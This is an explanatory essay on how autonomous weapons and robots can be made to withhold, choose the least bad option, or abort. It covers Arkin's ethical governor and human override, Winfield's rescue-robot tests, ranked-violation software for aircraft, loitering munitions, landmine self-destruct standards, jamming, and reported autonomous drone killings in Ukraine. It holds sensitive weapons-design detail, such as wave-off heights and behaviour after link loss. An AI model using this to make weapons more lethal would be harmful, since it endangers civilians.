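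*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) criticises the governor for the opposite reason, that it may block too many legitimate attacks and make the weapon useless to an army. Arkin's team intended it to be a bottleneck that forces a second opinion before the robot fires. Two scenarios are too few to show how many lawful attacks it would block.

Another objection in the same critique is that the governor does not learn. Arkin and his colleagues deliberately left out machine learning, because an operator cannot properly take responsibility for a machine whose behaviour he cannot predict. They would allow changes to the constraints only between missions, with an explanation to the operator. They also built a separate component that simulates guilt and changes the robot's behaviour after a violation.

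### The override and the responsibility advisor

A second program, the responsibility advisor, records who accepted responsibility for what. Before a mission, it checks whether the operator is authorised and when he last trained. He must then read and accept each obligation to use force and any prohibition that has changed since his training. The program shows case studies from the news for comparison with each obligation. Finally, he types his name.

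The operator can also override the governor during the mission. He can stop an attack that the governor has allowed immediately and on his own, as with an emergency stop button. To force an attack that it has blocked, he must read an explanation of each violated constraint and tick it off, and a second person, ideally his immediate superior, must also authorise the attack. The advisor logs the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against forcing a blocked attack and suggest that it may be wise to leave this option out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

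An override meant to stop an attack can end up permitting one, because both kinds of override use the same switch, which reverses the governor's current setting. Suppose the governor has permitted an attack and the operator uses the switch to stop it. An ambulance then approaches, and the governor changes its setting to "do not fire". If the operator's switch is still on, it reverses that setting too, and the weapon can fire. The two-person rule would prevent this if the software applied it again after every change. A simpler solution is a stop command that always means "do not fire", whatever the governor's setting. The accidental Patriot launch in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shoot-down shows why such details matter.

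The team had only partly implemented the advisor when they described it. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user preparing two missions. One was the cemetery mission, and the other was modelled on a video in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions both times. This shows that the program retrieved the right text, but the team was still studying whether it would change an operator's decisions. An operator who ticks the same boxes before every flight may stop reading them.

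Arkin's Army project also ran a survey, in which 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The sample was not representative, since a typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots and had a lot of computer experience. But even in this group, 56 per cent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, in open warfare or in covert operations.

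### When an obligation to fire meets a prohibition

The cemetery scenario contained this conflict. The robot's orders obliged it to fire on enemy fighters, but the law prohibited attacking them there. The governor tested the prohibitions first and never allowed an obligation to outweigh one. In effect, an "obligation" in this software is only an authorisation, because the robot breaks no rule that the governor enforces if it fails to meet one.

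The governor therefore treats holding fire (the "null response") as always permissible. That assumption is sound for a drone hunting convoys, but not for a gun defending a ship from an approaching missile when a ferry is in the line of fire.

On the ship, the governor would hold fire, as it did at the cemetery, even though the crew might die. It has no way to represent holding fire as wrong.

Arkin's best-known reply to worries about holding fire is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot at an unidentified figure because he could die if he waits, but a commander can sacrifice a robot, so it does not need to shoot before identifying the figure. The earlier rule for comparing expected deaths supports him. If the attack threatens only a robot, nobody dies because it held fire, so it should never fire to save itself at any risk to innocent people.

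This reply does not work for the ship, because 40 sailors are still aboard. Arkin and colleagues themselves note that a robot might act to defend soldiers under attack, and people could die in that case too if it holds fire.

They have another answer for extreme cases, drawn from the American philosopher Michael Walzer. The robot should obey the laws of war whatever the consequences, but people may be able to override those laws when catastrophe is imminent. In Walzer's view, the victims' rights still stand when a commander overrides them, so he must bear the guilt for doing so. This is close to Marcus's position that a wrong can remain even when somebody has taken the least bad option.

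But the override would usually be too slow for a defensive gun. Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds to read each of three violated constraints, and his superior needs another 5 to agree. That takes 20 seconds, and even the subsonic missile in the earlier table would hit the ship by then. A navy would have to decide beforehand whether the gun may fire past a ferry. It could also replace the governor with a planner that picks the least bad option, as other researchers have done for robots, but would then have to let the software weigh the ferry's passengers against the crew.

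### Governors outside weapons

Arkin told Robohub that he intended the design to be general, and his laboratory later developed an "intervening" governor for health care. According to Dennis and Fisher, it monitors conversations between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease. The disease can make a patient's face hard to read, which may lead to misunderstandings. If the software detects a problem such as raised voices, it responds with words or a gesture. Silence can be the wrong response in these conversations, so this governor must be able to start an action as well as block one.

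Other researchers have tried to prove that such software follows its rules. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) noted little direct work on formally verifying ethical principles in practical autonomous systems. Verification can prove mathematically that a governor never lets a prohibited plan through, but not that the prohibitions are the right ones or that the sensors are accurate.

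Two papers from 2026 address gaps left by checking one action at a time. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a region of unacceptable states from which a system can no longer return to an ethical one, much like inevitable collision states in robotics. A controller using this idea would have to keep the system out of that region, whereas Arkin's governor relies on stopping always being good enough. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes assessing a system's behaviour over time and keeping a running total of how far it departs from what is acceptable. Checking each attack separately against the invented limit of 0.5 expected deaths would let a drone carry out ten attacks at 0.4 each, for a total of four expected deaths.

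A governor for robot arms, also from 2026, uses machine learning where Arkin used written rules. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on everyday descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It reads a description of the arm's next task and calculates a risk score:

*R* = 0.6*u* + 0.2(1 − *m*) + 0.2*v*

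Here *u* is the estimated probability that the task is unsafe, *m* is the larger of the probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", and *v* is the variance of those two probabilities. The second term is largest when the two probabilities are equal and the third when they are furthest apart, so the terms partly cancel out and the score depends mainly on *u*. If the score is below a set threshold, the arm performs the task. Otherwise it moves to a predefined safe pose, which serves as its null response.

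The model classified about 73 per cent of cases correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 cases it should have flagged (about a third) and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. Its errors on new examples grew as training continued, a sign that it was memorising the training data. The researchers tested it on simulated task descriptions, without cameras or a real arm, and left trials with real industrial robots for later. They intend it to supplement ordinary safety controllers that sense physical hazards, so a missed warning would be less dangerous than in a weapon.

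Moving to a safe pose is a good default for a robot arm stacking boxes near a worker. But if the arm is holding a heavy part above someone's hands, moving away or letting go could injure them, and the designer would need to give it a different way to stop.

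## The robot that could not save both people: prototypes that choose the least bad option

Arkin's governor can only block an attack, so it doesn't help when blocking the attack would also be wrong. Other roboticists have written software that compares all of a robot's options, including doing nothing, and picks the one that does the least harm. In the best-known test, one small robot had to keep two others from driving into a hole.

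### One robot and two people at risk

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts what each possible action would do to the robot and to anyone nearby. In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole. The engine scores the danger to each of them from 0 for safe to 10 for falling in, with 4 for a low-speed collision. If the robot stands still or turns left, it stays safe (0) but the person falls in (10). If it drives straight on, both fall in (10 each). If it turns right, it may bump into the person before they reach the hole (4 each).

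When all the robot's actions leave the person equally safe, it does what is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for her. Here it turns right and accepts a collision, which a strict rule against hitting people would forbid.

In the laboratory, the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and a second robot, H, played the person. H could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it swerved to avoid obstacles, so A could save H by getting in its way. Every half-second, A's engine simulated the next 10 seconds for about 30 possible moves. When only H was at risk, A saved it in every run.

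The team then added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, reports that in 33 runs, A saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. He adds that in those 14 runs there was clearly time to save one.

A lost that time by changing direction. It would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other and turn towards that one instead. The engine chose again every half-second, with no memory of its previous choice. This let each new prediction correct errors in the last one, but when the two rescues scored almost the same, nothing kept A on course. In one failed run, A detected the danger to both robots 5.7 seconds after the start, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either. The engine could make nine or ten choices in that interval.

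Even one reversal can leave A too little time to save either robot. Suppose A needs 4 seconds to reach either robot and both will reach the hole in 5 seconds. If A drives towards H for 1 second and spends another second returning to its starting point, it has 3 seconds left for a journey that takes 4.

Across the 33 runs, A saved 22 of the 66 robots at risk. If it had picked one in each run and stuck to that choice, it would have saved at least 33, assuming Winfield is right that there was always time for one. It could have picked by coin toss. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted a passage from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots choose at random between equal harms and then don't hesitate. Committing to one choice has a risk, since H might turn away from the hole by itself while A is still rushing to save it. A designer could let A change course only when the new choice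 is better by a clear margin.

Many philosophers would say that saving either robot was permissible, as in the case of the swimmer, although the experiment is often described as a robot facing an ethical dilemma. In the 14 failed runs, A had a permissible option but lost it by delaying.

A defensive gun could fail in the same way. Suppose two missiles are 5 seconds from hitting a ship, and the gun must fire at one continuously for 3 seconds to destroy it. The gun can destroy one missile by staying on it, but will destroy neither if it switches every 2 seconds. It would also have to work with much poorer information than A, which got everyone's position from a laboratory tracking system and ran its simulations on a laptop beside the arena.

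### Ranking the violations

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed software that ranks wrongs in advance, for use in unmanned civilian aircraft. In normal flight the aircraft uses stored plans that comply with the rules of the air. If no stored plan applies, or the ones it has tried aren't working, the software requests new ones from a separate route planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical principles it might violate.

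People have already ranked those principles for each phase of the flight, with higher numbers for worse violations. The software selects a plan that violates none of them if one exists. Otherwise, it selects the plan whose worst violation has the lowest number. If two plans tie, it selects the one with fewer violations at that rank, and if they still tie, it compares the next rank down.

In one of the team's scenarios, an aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner offers three sites:

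| Landing site | Principles at risk, with their ranks | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), minimum flying height (2), own aircraft (1) | 4 |
| Field with people in it | People (5), minimum flying height (2) | 5 |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), minimum flying height (2) | 4 |

The software rejects the field with people because its worst violation ranks 5. The other two sites each have one violation at rank 4, so they tie. At rank 3, the field with power lines has a violation and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road. If the camera then detected a car on the road, the planner would have to add "people (5)" to that plan, and the aircraft would choose the field with power lines instead.

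Arkin's governor treats a prohibition as absolute, whereas this software may break any principle if every other plan is worse. But it checks only whether a plan puts a principle at risk, not how likely or serious the harm is. A tiny chance of hitting one person counts the same as a near certainty of hitting fifty. This is a serious weakness in a weapon, because proportionality depends on how much civilian harm an attacker expects. The team assumed that their aircraft would operate only in civilian settings.

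### What the proof covers

Dennis and her colleagues wanted evidence that could persuade an aviation regulator, so they used model checking. A model checker is a program that tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system, or of a simplified model of it, whereas ordinary testing samples only some runs.

In one scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The unmanned aircraft turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three more plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk, could hit objects on the ground (rank 3) and breaks the height rule (rank 2). The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so the plans could succeed or fail in any order. In all 54 states it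 explored, whenever the chosen plan violated a principle, every plan not yet tried violated one at least as serious. Each property took less than half a minute to check.

This proves that the software follows its ranking. It does not prove that the aircraft does the least harm, which also depends on several things outside the proof:

- The sensors must be right. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, claim only that the software picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".
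- The planner must find the good options and label them correctly. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand.
- The designers must have foreseen every type of situation, and the aircraft must be in only one at a time. If two overlap, the software may have no way to compare a principle from one with a principle from the other.
- The ranking must be the right one.

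The predecessor to the 2016 paper accidentally shows how a ranking can go wrong. In another scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a second aircraft with people aboard. The text ranks hitting the second aircraft as the worst outcome, and the software turns the first one left. But the printed code lists the four ranks in reverse order, probably by mistake. An aircraft using the printed ranks would continue straight on, and a model checker would still confirm that it had followed its ranking.

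The properties also contain no deadline. In the intruder scenario, the aircraft tries a plan, waits to see whether it works and then tries the next. Suppose the two aircraft are 3 kilometres apart and closing at 150 metres a second, so they have 20 seconds before they meet. If each attempt takes 8 seconds, the aircraft turns right, then left, and starts back to base with 4 seconds left. Returning to base at once might have been safer, but the ranking puts it after turning left. The aircraft could therefore follow the ranking at every step and still collide with the intruder.

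Dennis and Fisher found that most software of this kind makes some compromise to run in real time. A later version of Winfield's engine, for example, evaluated only a limited set of actions. The least bad option in a short list may be much worse than one the software never evaluated.

### Mission orders with a third exit

Don Brutzman's group at the US Naval Postgraduate School tries to settle such conflicts before the vehicle leaves. The group bases its approach on how a naval crew works from written orders. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes an underwater vehicle ordered to search area A, take a sample there, search area B and meet another vehicle before going to a recovery point. The orders specify what to do next if each step succeeds or fails. For instance, if the search of area A fails, the vehicle skips the sample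 and goes to area B.

The group first added ethical constraints as conditions on each step and treated a violation as an ordinary failure. This was awkward because it may be best to search somewhere else after an unsuccessful search, but to go home when a violation is imminent. They therefore suggested a separate exit for violations. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022), a step has three exits: success, final failure, and recognition that continuing would violate a constraint.

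Suppose the vehicle is following an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine reserve, which the vehicle may not enter. Under the 2013 design, it either returns to base or refers the decision to a commander. Someone writes these options into its orders before the mission, so the vehicle does not have to devise a response when it reaches the reserve.

The exit works only if the vehicle takes it early enough. If the vehicle travels at 5 metres a second and needs a minute to turn round, it must start turning at least 300 metres from the boundary. If a commander takes 10 minutes to reply and the vehicle continues the chase while it waits, it must send its request at least 3.3 kilometres from the boundary. The part of the software that chooses between exits does not represent continuous time, so the designers have to build these distances into the definition of an "imminent" violation.

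Orders in this form are short enough for people to check completely. With only success and failure exits, the example mission can unfold in 18 ways, counting success or failure at the recovery point. If each of the first four steps also has a third exit that leads straight to recovery, it can unfold in 34 ways. An officer could read all of them in an afternoon and take responsibility for the result. The 2022 version can also use automated logic to show that no run of the mission breaks a constraint, and it can require a human commander's approval before lethal force.

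Those proofs assume that the vehicle can recognise an imminent violation and that the mission plan has already resolved any competing ethical priorities. The third exit therefore helps to avoid a conflict that somebody foresaw, but the orders need a further rule for cases where the way home is also impermissible. Working underwater also makes the problem easier. The group notes that there are few civilians underwater, and an underwater vehicle, unlike a missile, can often stop and wait for instructions.

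### Withhold, take the least bad, or leave earlier

These prototypes and Arkin's governor suggest three policies for a weapon that might run out of permissible options. The weapon can withhold force, take the least bad option, or leave while doing so is still permissible.

| Policy | What people must know or decide beforehand | How it fails when time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | That not firing will be permissible throughout the engagement | The weapon has already fired, or the people it was defending die |
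| Take the least bad | How to rank the possible wrongs, and what each option would do | Options disappear while the software compares or tries them, or it acts on a wrong label |
| Leave earlier | How the situation could develop, and how long each exit takes | The warning comes after the last exit has closed |

In the truck example, it is too late to withhold fire once the munition has begun its dive. If an ambulance arrives in the last 2 seconds, software that takes the least bad option can only choose between hitting the people in the ambulance and hitting the people on the verge. Software that leaves earlier would already have turned the munition toward the field because the road was not clear. It would also turn away many times when no ambulance was coming, which an attacker can usually accept.

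Leaving earlier requires software that looks beyond its next action. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the consequence engine so that a model checker could examine it. They put a robot and two people on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, because that was the safe square nearest its goal. The engine allowed this move because neither person was in danger yet. But from that corner, the hole could lie between the robot and the second person. The first person never fell in, while the second fell in about 72 per cent of the time.

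The robot's first move broke no rule, but it caused the harm by putting a rescue out of reach. The robot then chose correctly among its remaining options. The researchers acknowledge that their engine simulates one action at a time and cannot predict when an action will leave the robot with only unethical options. A designer could have the engine simulate several moves ahead, or make the robot stay where it can reach both people. Looking further ahead takes more computing time and produces less reliable predictions.

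On a ship, leaving earlier is mostly the captain's job, since software cannot move a warship clear of a ferry in 10 seconds. If the enemy still attacks when the ferry is in the way, only the first two policies are available.

A designer can combine the policies. An attack weapon could leave the engagement early, hold fire if it has not yet fired, and use a ranking of bad options only when both have failed. A defensive gun needs its ranking sooner, because holding fire may be one of the bad options. Both weapons need a deadline for choosing and a rule against switching afterwards, or they may lose their last good option, as Winfield's robot did.

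### Does a ranking decide in advance who dies?

If a navy ranks its crew above the passengers on a ferry, an official has chosen who should die, months before the missile appears and without knowing how many people will be on the ferry. We may forgive a captain who makes a terrible choice in 3 seconds, but it is harder to forgive an official who had months to think and wrote the choice into software that will apply it every time.

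Winfield's team had a similar concern and deliberately gave their robot no rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. Without one, small differences in where and when the robots started determined who was saved in 19 runs, and nobody was saved in the other 14.

A gun that always holds fire near a ferry also applies a ranking, since it protects the passengers by leaving the crew at greater risk. A navy could defend that ranking by arguing that killing people is worse than failing to save them. This position is respectable, but the navy should state it so that the crew know what the gun will do and can prepare decoys or shelter. The argument doesn't work for the munition in its last 2 seconds, when doing nothing kills the people in the ambulance.

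Writing the ranking down at least lets lawyers, commanders and the public object to it before anyone dies. They could, for instance, reject a ranking that allowed disproportionate attacks, because no ranking can make those lawful. In Dennis's design, the software cannot change the ranking that people give it. Agreeing on a ranking is still difficult, and Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking the people affected about their values does not by itself guarantee that a system behaves correctly.

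A written ranking could also make commanders careless. If the ranking covers every conflict, they may take less care to avoid one and send the weapon down busier roads. An armed force could discourage this by investigating every use of the ranking as an accident, even when the software followed it correctly.

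## Missiles and drones that can, or cannot, be called off after launch

Anyone who calls off a missile or drone in flight must decide where it comes down and in what state, because it still has speed, weight and usually a live warhead. Stopping a gun from firing leaves no such decision. Engineers have six main ways to stop a missile or drone after launch, and any of them can hurt somebody.

### Six ways to stop

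| Way of stopping | What it needs | What harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the final attack and keep circling | Fuel, and a weapon that can circle | None at first, but the fuel runs out and another kind of stop must follow |
| Wave off: break off the dive and climb away | Height, power, and a command or sensor reading in time | The weapon may later crash among other people |
| Divert to empty ground | Enough height or fuel to get there, and recent knowledge that the ground is empty | An explosion or fire if somebody is there after all |
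| Return and land | Fuel for the whole way back, navigation, and a way to make the warhead safe | An armed weapon may crash on the people who launched it |
| Self-destruct | A working fuze and, in flight, enough height | Fragments fall over a wide area, and an explosion on the ground can kill anyone nearby |
| Self-deactivate, so that the warhead cannot explode | A switch in the fuze, or a part that runs down | The body still hits something, and an unexploded warhead stays there |

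A ballistic missile cannot circle or fly home, so its designers are largely limited to the last two. A propeller-driven munition can use all six, but it loses some of them as it flies. For example, one that can fly for 40 minutes at 30 metres a second might have to search an area 18 kilometres away. The flight takes 10 minutes each way, which leaves 20 minutes for searching. If a wind of 10 metres a second blows towards the target, the outward flight takes 7.5 minutes but the return takes 15, which leaves only 17.5 minutes for searching. After that, the munition can still hold off attacking but can no longer get home.

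A wave-off depends on height. A munition that dives at speed *v* and at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, and pulls up with an acceleration *a*, loses this much height before it is level:

*h* = *v*²(1 − cos *θ*) / *a*

The munition loses 24 metres of height if it is diving at 45 degrees and 50 metres a second and pulls up at 30 metres per second squared (about three times gravity). At 100 metres a second it loses 98 metres, because the height lost grows with the square of the speed. It loses even more before the operator reacts. In the 3.5 seconds that the operator in the truck example needed, the slower munition drops another 124 metres and the faster one 247. The problem therefore has to be visible while the slower munition is still about 150 metres up and the faster one about 345.

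Diversion works best if someone has chosen empty ground before launch. From a height of 300 metres, a munition that glides 8 metres forward for every metre it descends can reach a field 2.4 kilometres away, even if its engine has failed. Its software could keep it within gliding distance of at least one chosen field and turn it back before it flew out of reach of them all. This stop-before-choice design would keep the munition out of the middle of most large cities.

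If the munition must come down among people, switching off the warhead is usually better than setting it off. A 10-kilogram body hitting the ground at 50 metres a second has about 12,500 joules of energy, whereas 3 kilograms of explosive release over 12 million. The falling body can still kill a person it hits, and the unexploded warhead may lie in a garden until a child finds it. Self-destruction at a safe height would prevent the warhead from being left behind.

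### The Harop and the Harpy

Two loitering munitions made by Israel Aerospace Industries show the difference between a weapon that an operator can stop and one that would have to stop itself. The Harop sends video to an operator, who can choose a target and abort the attack, returning the munition to circling. The older Harpy searches for enemy radar signals and dives on a radar without an operator's approval. The Harop can also home in on radars by itself, so how much its crew can stop depends on the mode they choose.

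An operator can abort a Harop only if the link is working, the operator is watching, and the munition is high enough to pull up. A Harpy needs none of these to attack, so any means of stopping it has to be built in, such as a timer that destroys it if it has found no radar. The enemy can also interrupt the attack by switching off the radar whose signal the Harpy is following, but people in danger nearby have no way to do this.

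A radar is a comparatively safe target for an autonomous weapon because few civilian objects give off the same signal. But a receiver that detects radar pulses cannot detect an ambulance parked beside the antenna. To make the Harpy turn away from the ambulance, a designer would have to add a camera and software to interpret the picture. Otherwise, the commander has to be sure before launch that no civilians will be near any radar the Harpy might find during its search, which can last for hours.

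### What landmine law requires

Landmines are the oldest autonomous weapons, and the law on them sets a numerical standard for stopping them. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps, is attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that mines dropped from aircraft or delivered by artillery or missiles must have both self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms.

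The treaty's technical annex requires that no more than 10 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The same figures apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside fenced, marked and guarded areas.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still be active after 120. If 1,000 do remain, the backup must disable at least 99 per cent of them. The 990 disabled mines still contain explosive, so somebody has to clear them. The 9,000 that destroy themselves also endanger anyone standing beside them when they explode.

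The backup to a mine's self-destruct charge relies on a component that runs down, typically a battery. A flat battery may prevent the charge from firing, but it also disables a mine whose fuze needs electricity, so the backup is fail-safe. A drone whose battery fails will fall, and if its fuze works by impact alone, the warhead will explode wherever it lands. A designer can build in the same safeguard by making the drone's fuze depend on the battery that keeps it flying.

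To show with 95 per cent confidence that a mine meets the standard of fewer than one failure in 1,000, a manufacturer has to test about 3,000 mines without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Some mines have done far worse. Human Rights Watch cites court documents according to which 40 per cent of the anti-personnel mines in one American self-destructing system were hazardous duds. Production of that system ended in 1993, before the treaty set its figures, and a dud is not necessarily a mine that remains active. The US Department of Defense (2004) similarly objected that a draft GAO report on mines in the Gulf War confused landmines with other unexploded munitions and so implied too high a failure rate for the mines.

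The treaty's time limits are too long for a drone, which needs to stop within seconds or minutes. But a drone's manufacturer could state the same kinds of figure, such as how many in 1,000 will still be able to explode an hour after launch. It could also add a backup that does not share the main mechanism's faults.

### When the link is lost

Jamming drowns out radio signals, so a drone that depends on them may lose navigation, contact with its operator, or both. Outlook India (2026) explains that some drones use cameras and visual recognition to keep flying their missions. According to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian intelligence thinks jamming is why the Russian V2U compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. A person can still approve the target of a drone that navigates by itself, unless jamming also blocks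 the video. If it does, and the armed force didn't choose the exact target before launch, it must give up the attack or let the software select a target.

The same jamming blocks a command to stop. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people entered before launch still matters for deciding who is liable. Those inputs are also the only control people still have over the drone. If the ambulance appears after the link is lost, the duty to cancel an attack can have no effect unless something on board responds to the ambulance.

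Armed forces may also give up the link voluntarily, because radio signals can reveal a drone's approach and its crew's location. UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* (2026) reports that in early November 2026 a Ukrainian battalion destroyed a five-storey building from which Russian crews were directing drone strikes. A UN panel reported in 2021 that munitions used in Libya could attack without a data connection to their operator, according to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021), though it was unclear whether they had killed anyone.

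A drone could listen for a command to turn back without transmitting anything itself. Such a command is harder to jam than video because the transmitter can put more energy into each bit. If the video takes 2 million bits a second and a coded command takes 100 bits spread over 10 seconds, the same transmitter puts 200,000 times as much energy into each bit of the command. Ten seconds is too slow for a drone already in its dive, but it would be enough to recall one that is still 5 minutes away, for example after a ceasefire. The command would need a secret code, or the enemy could send it too. Strong jamming may still block the command, so the drone also needs a way to stop without receiving a message.

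The most cautious design would make the weapon break off its attack whenever it lost its link to the operator. An enemy could then defeat every attack with a jammer, so few armies would want this design in a war where jamming is constant. The Pentagon's policy for semi-autonomous weapons is less restrictive and lets a weapon that has lost its link continue only against targets a person has already selected. A weapon that is allowed to keep searching has to stop on its own when it reaches a time limit or the edge of a set area, or when it is unsure of its target.

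A clock is the simplest trigger, and jamming cannot stop it, but it takes no account of what is happening below.

A weapon can stay within an area limit only if it can determine its position, which is difficult if jamming also blocks satellite navigation. A drone whose estimate of its position drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown may be 600 metres off after 30 kilometres. To stay within a permitted square 2 kilometres wide, it has to keep 600 metres away from every edge, which leaves a square 800 metres wide. A drone that can still fix its position by matching the ground to stored photographs can use more of the square.

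Of the three triggers, only doubt can stop an attack because of an ambulance. The software might break off if an object matches its training images poorly, if smoke hides the surroundings, or if the ground does not look like the stored photographs. But recognition software can assign high confidence to a wrong identification, so an armed force also needs the time and area limits. It must also decide which of the six stops each trigger sets off, because breaking off over a city only postpones the problem if the drone has nowhere to go.

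### The test near Bakhmut, 2024

*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (New Scientist, June 2026) reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. By his account, ten quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode", to find and attack whatever was in a given area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. According to him, the drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video.

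Nobody could watch the attack, so the company later sent piloted drones to the area. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that they found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. On a front line, a shell or another drone might have been responsible. Pictures from just before the test, with the soldiers alive and the truck intact, would make the claim that the autonomous drone killed them much stronger.

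Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy and that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and could benefit from a story about how deadly they are. But the story is awkward for his country. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Ukraine bans its drones from targeting people autonomously in the final stage of an attack, and that officials said at a press conference that humans have the final say. The test probably took place, but the deaths are less certain.

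The account also doesn't explain what happened to most of the ten drones. Even if three separate drones hit the two soldiers and the truck, the other seven may have crashed, missed, or hit something that the piloted drones did not find. Anyone judging whether such a weapon is safe would want to know which, but without video or logs there may be no way to find out. The company says it has not repeated the trial. One academic took the test as evidence that keeping people involved is militarily more effective, but the company might equally have stopped because of the ban.

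Nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that the attack was forced. It was a test, so its organisers could choose the day. Piloted drones could reach the same area afterwards, so unless jamming was heavier during the test, one might have been able to look first or to carry out the attack. Soldiers and military trucks are usually lawful targets, but a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is not, and a drone that attacks everything it sees will attack him too.

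For most of the flight, the drones were also physically able to abort the attack. A quadcopter can hover, back away or land in a field, which makes it one of the easiest weapons to stop. Battery life limited how long the drones could search, and they were apparently confined to one area. As Kokhanovskyy describes them, they had no mechanism for calling off an attack when it was unclear who a person was or what he was doing.

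### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The regional governor at first reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, according to Glavcom's *Російський дрон вдарив по АЗС у Запоріжжі*.

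The New York Times published an investigation in August, based on information from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic specialists who examined the wreckage. The drone was a Molniya, a small plywood and foam aircraft that an operator normally steers using a camera in its nose. Investigators believe this one had no operator after launch. In their reconstruction, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a Russian crew sent the drone towards the station, and its software was to select the exact point to hit, probably a propane tank. On the way, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

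Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence behind the investigation. Each finding supports only part of the conclusion:

| Finding | What it shows | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them by radio | That nobody was steering them at all, since some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead |
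| A computer module held pictures of the terrain | The drone could find its way by camera | That it selected its own target, since a drone flying to a fixed point could use the same pictures |
| The code listed kinds of object to recognise and attack | The software was built to select targets | That it did so on this flight, and that it selected a propane tank |
| Reporters photographed modules in two drones, and Nvidia identified them as its Jetson Orin | What hardware those two drones carried | That the drone that killed three people carried the same, since the article does not show its wreckage |

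Investigators would probably have noticed a fibre-optic cable, and Ukrainian officials say they read the data on a module from this attack as well. These findings make it likely that the drone was autonomous, and they are much stronger than the evidence from Bakhmut. But they come almost entirely from Ukrainian sources, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed them. Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) reported on 1 July that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described a Molniya attacking without a pilot. He is also Ukrainian, but he made the claim five days before the strike, so it was not invented to explain these deaths.

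The choice of target is the weakest part of the reconstruction because the drone never reached one. Three people died when it hit a building on the way, as an ordinary preprogrammed drone might have done, so the choice of target did not directly cause their deaths. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. That is accurate if the investigators are right about the drone, but it does not mean that the software selected the three people as targets.

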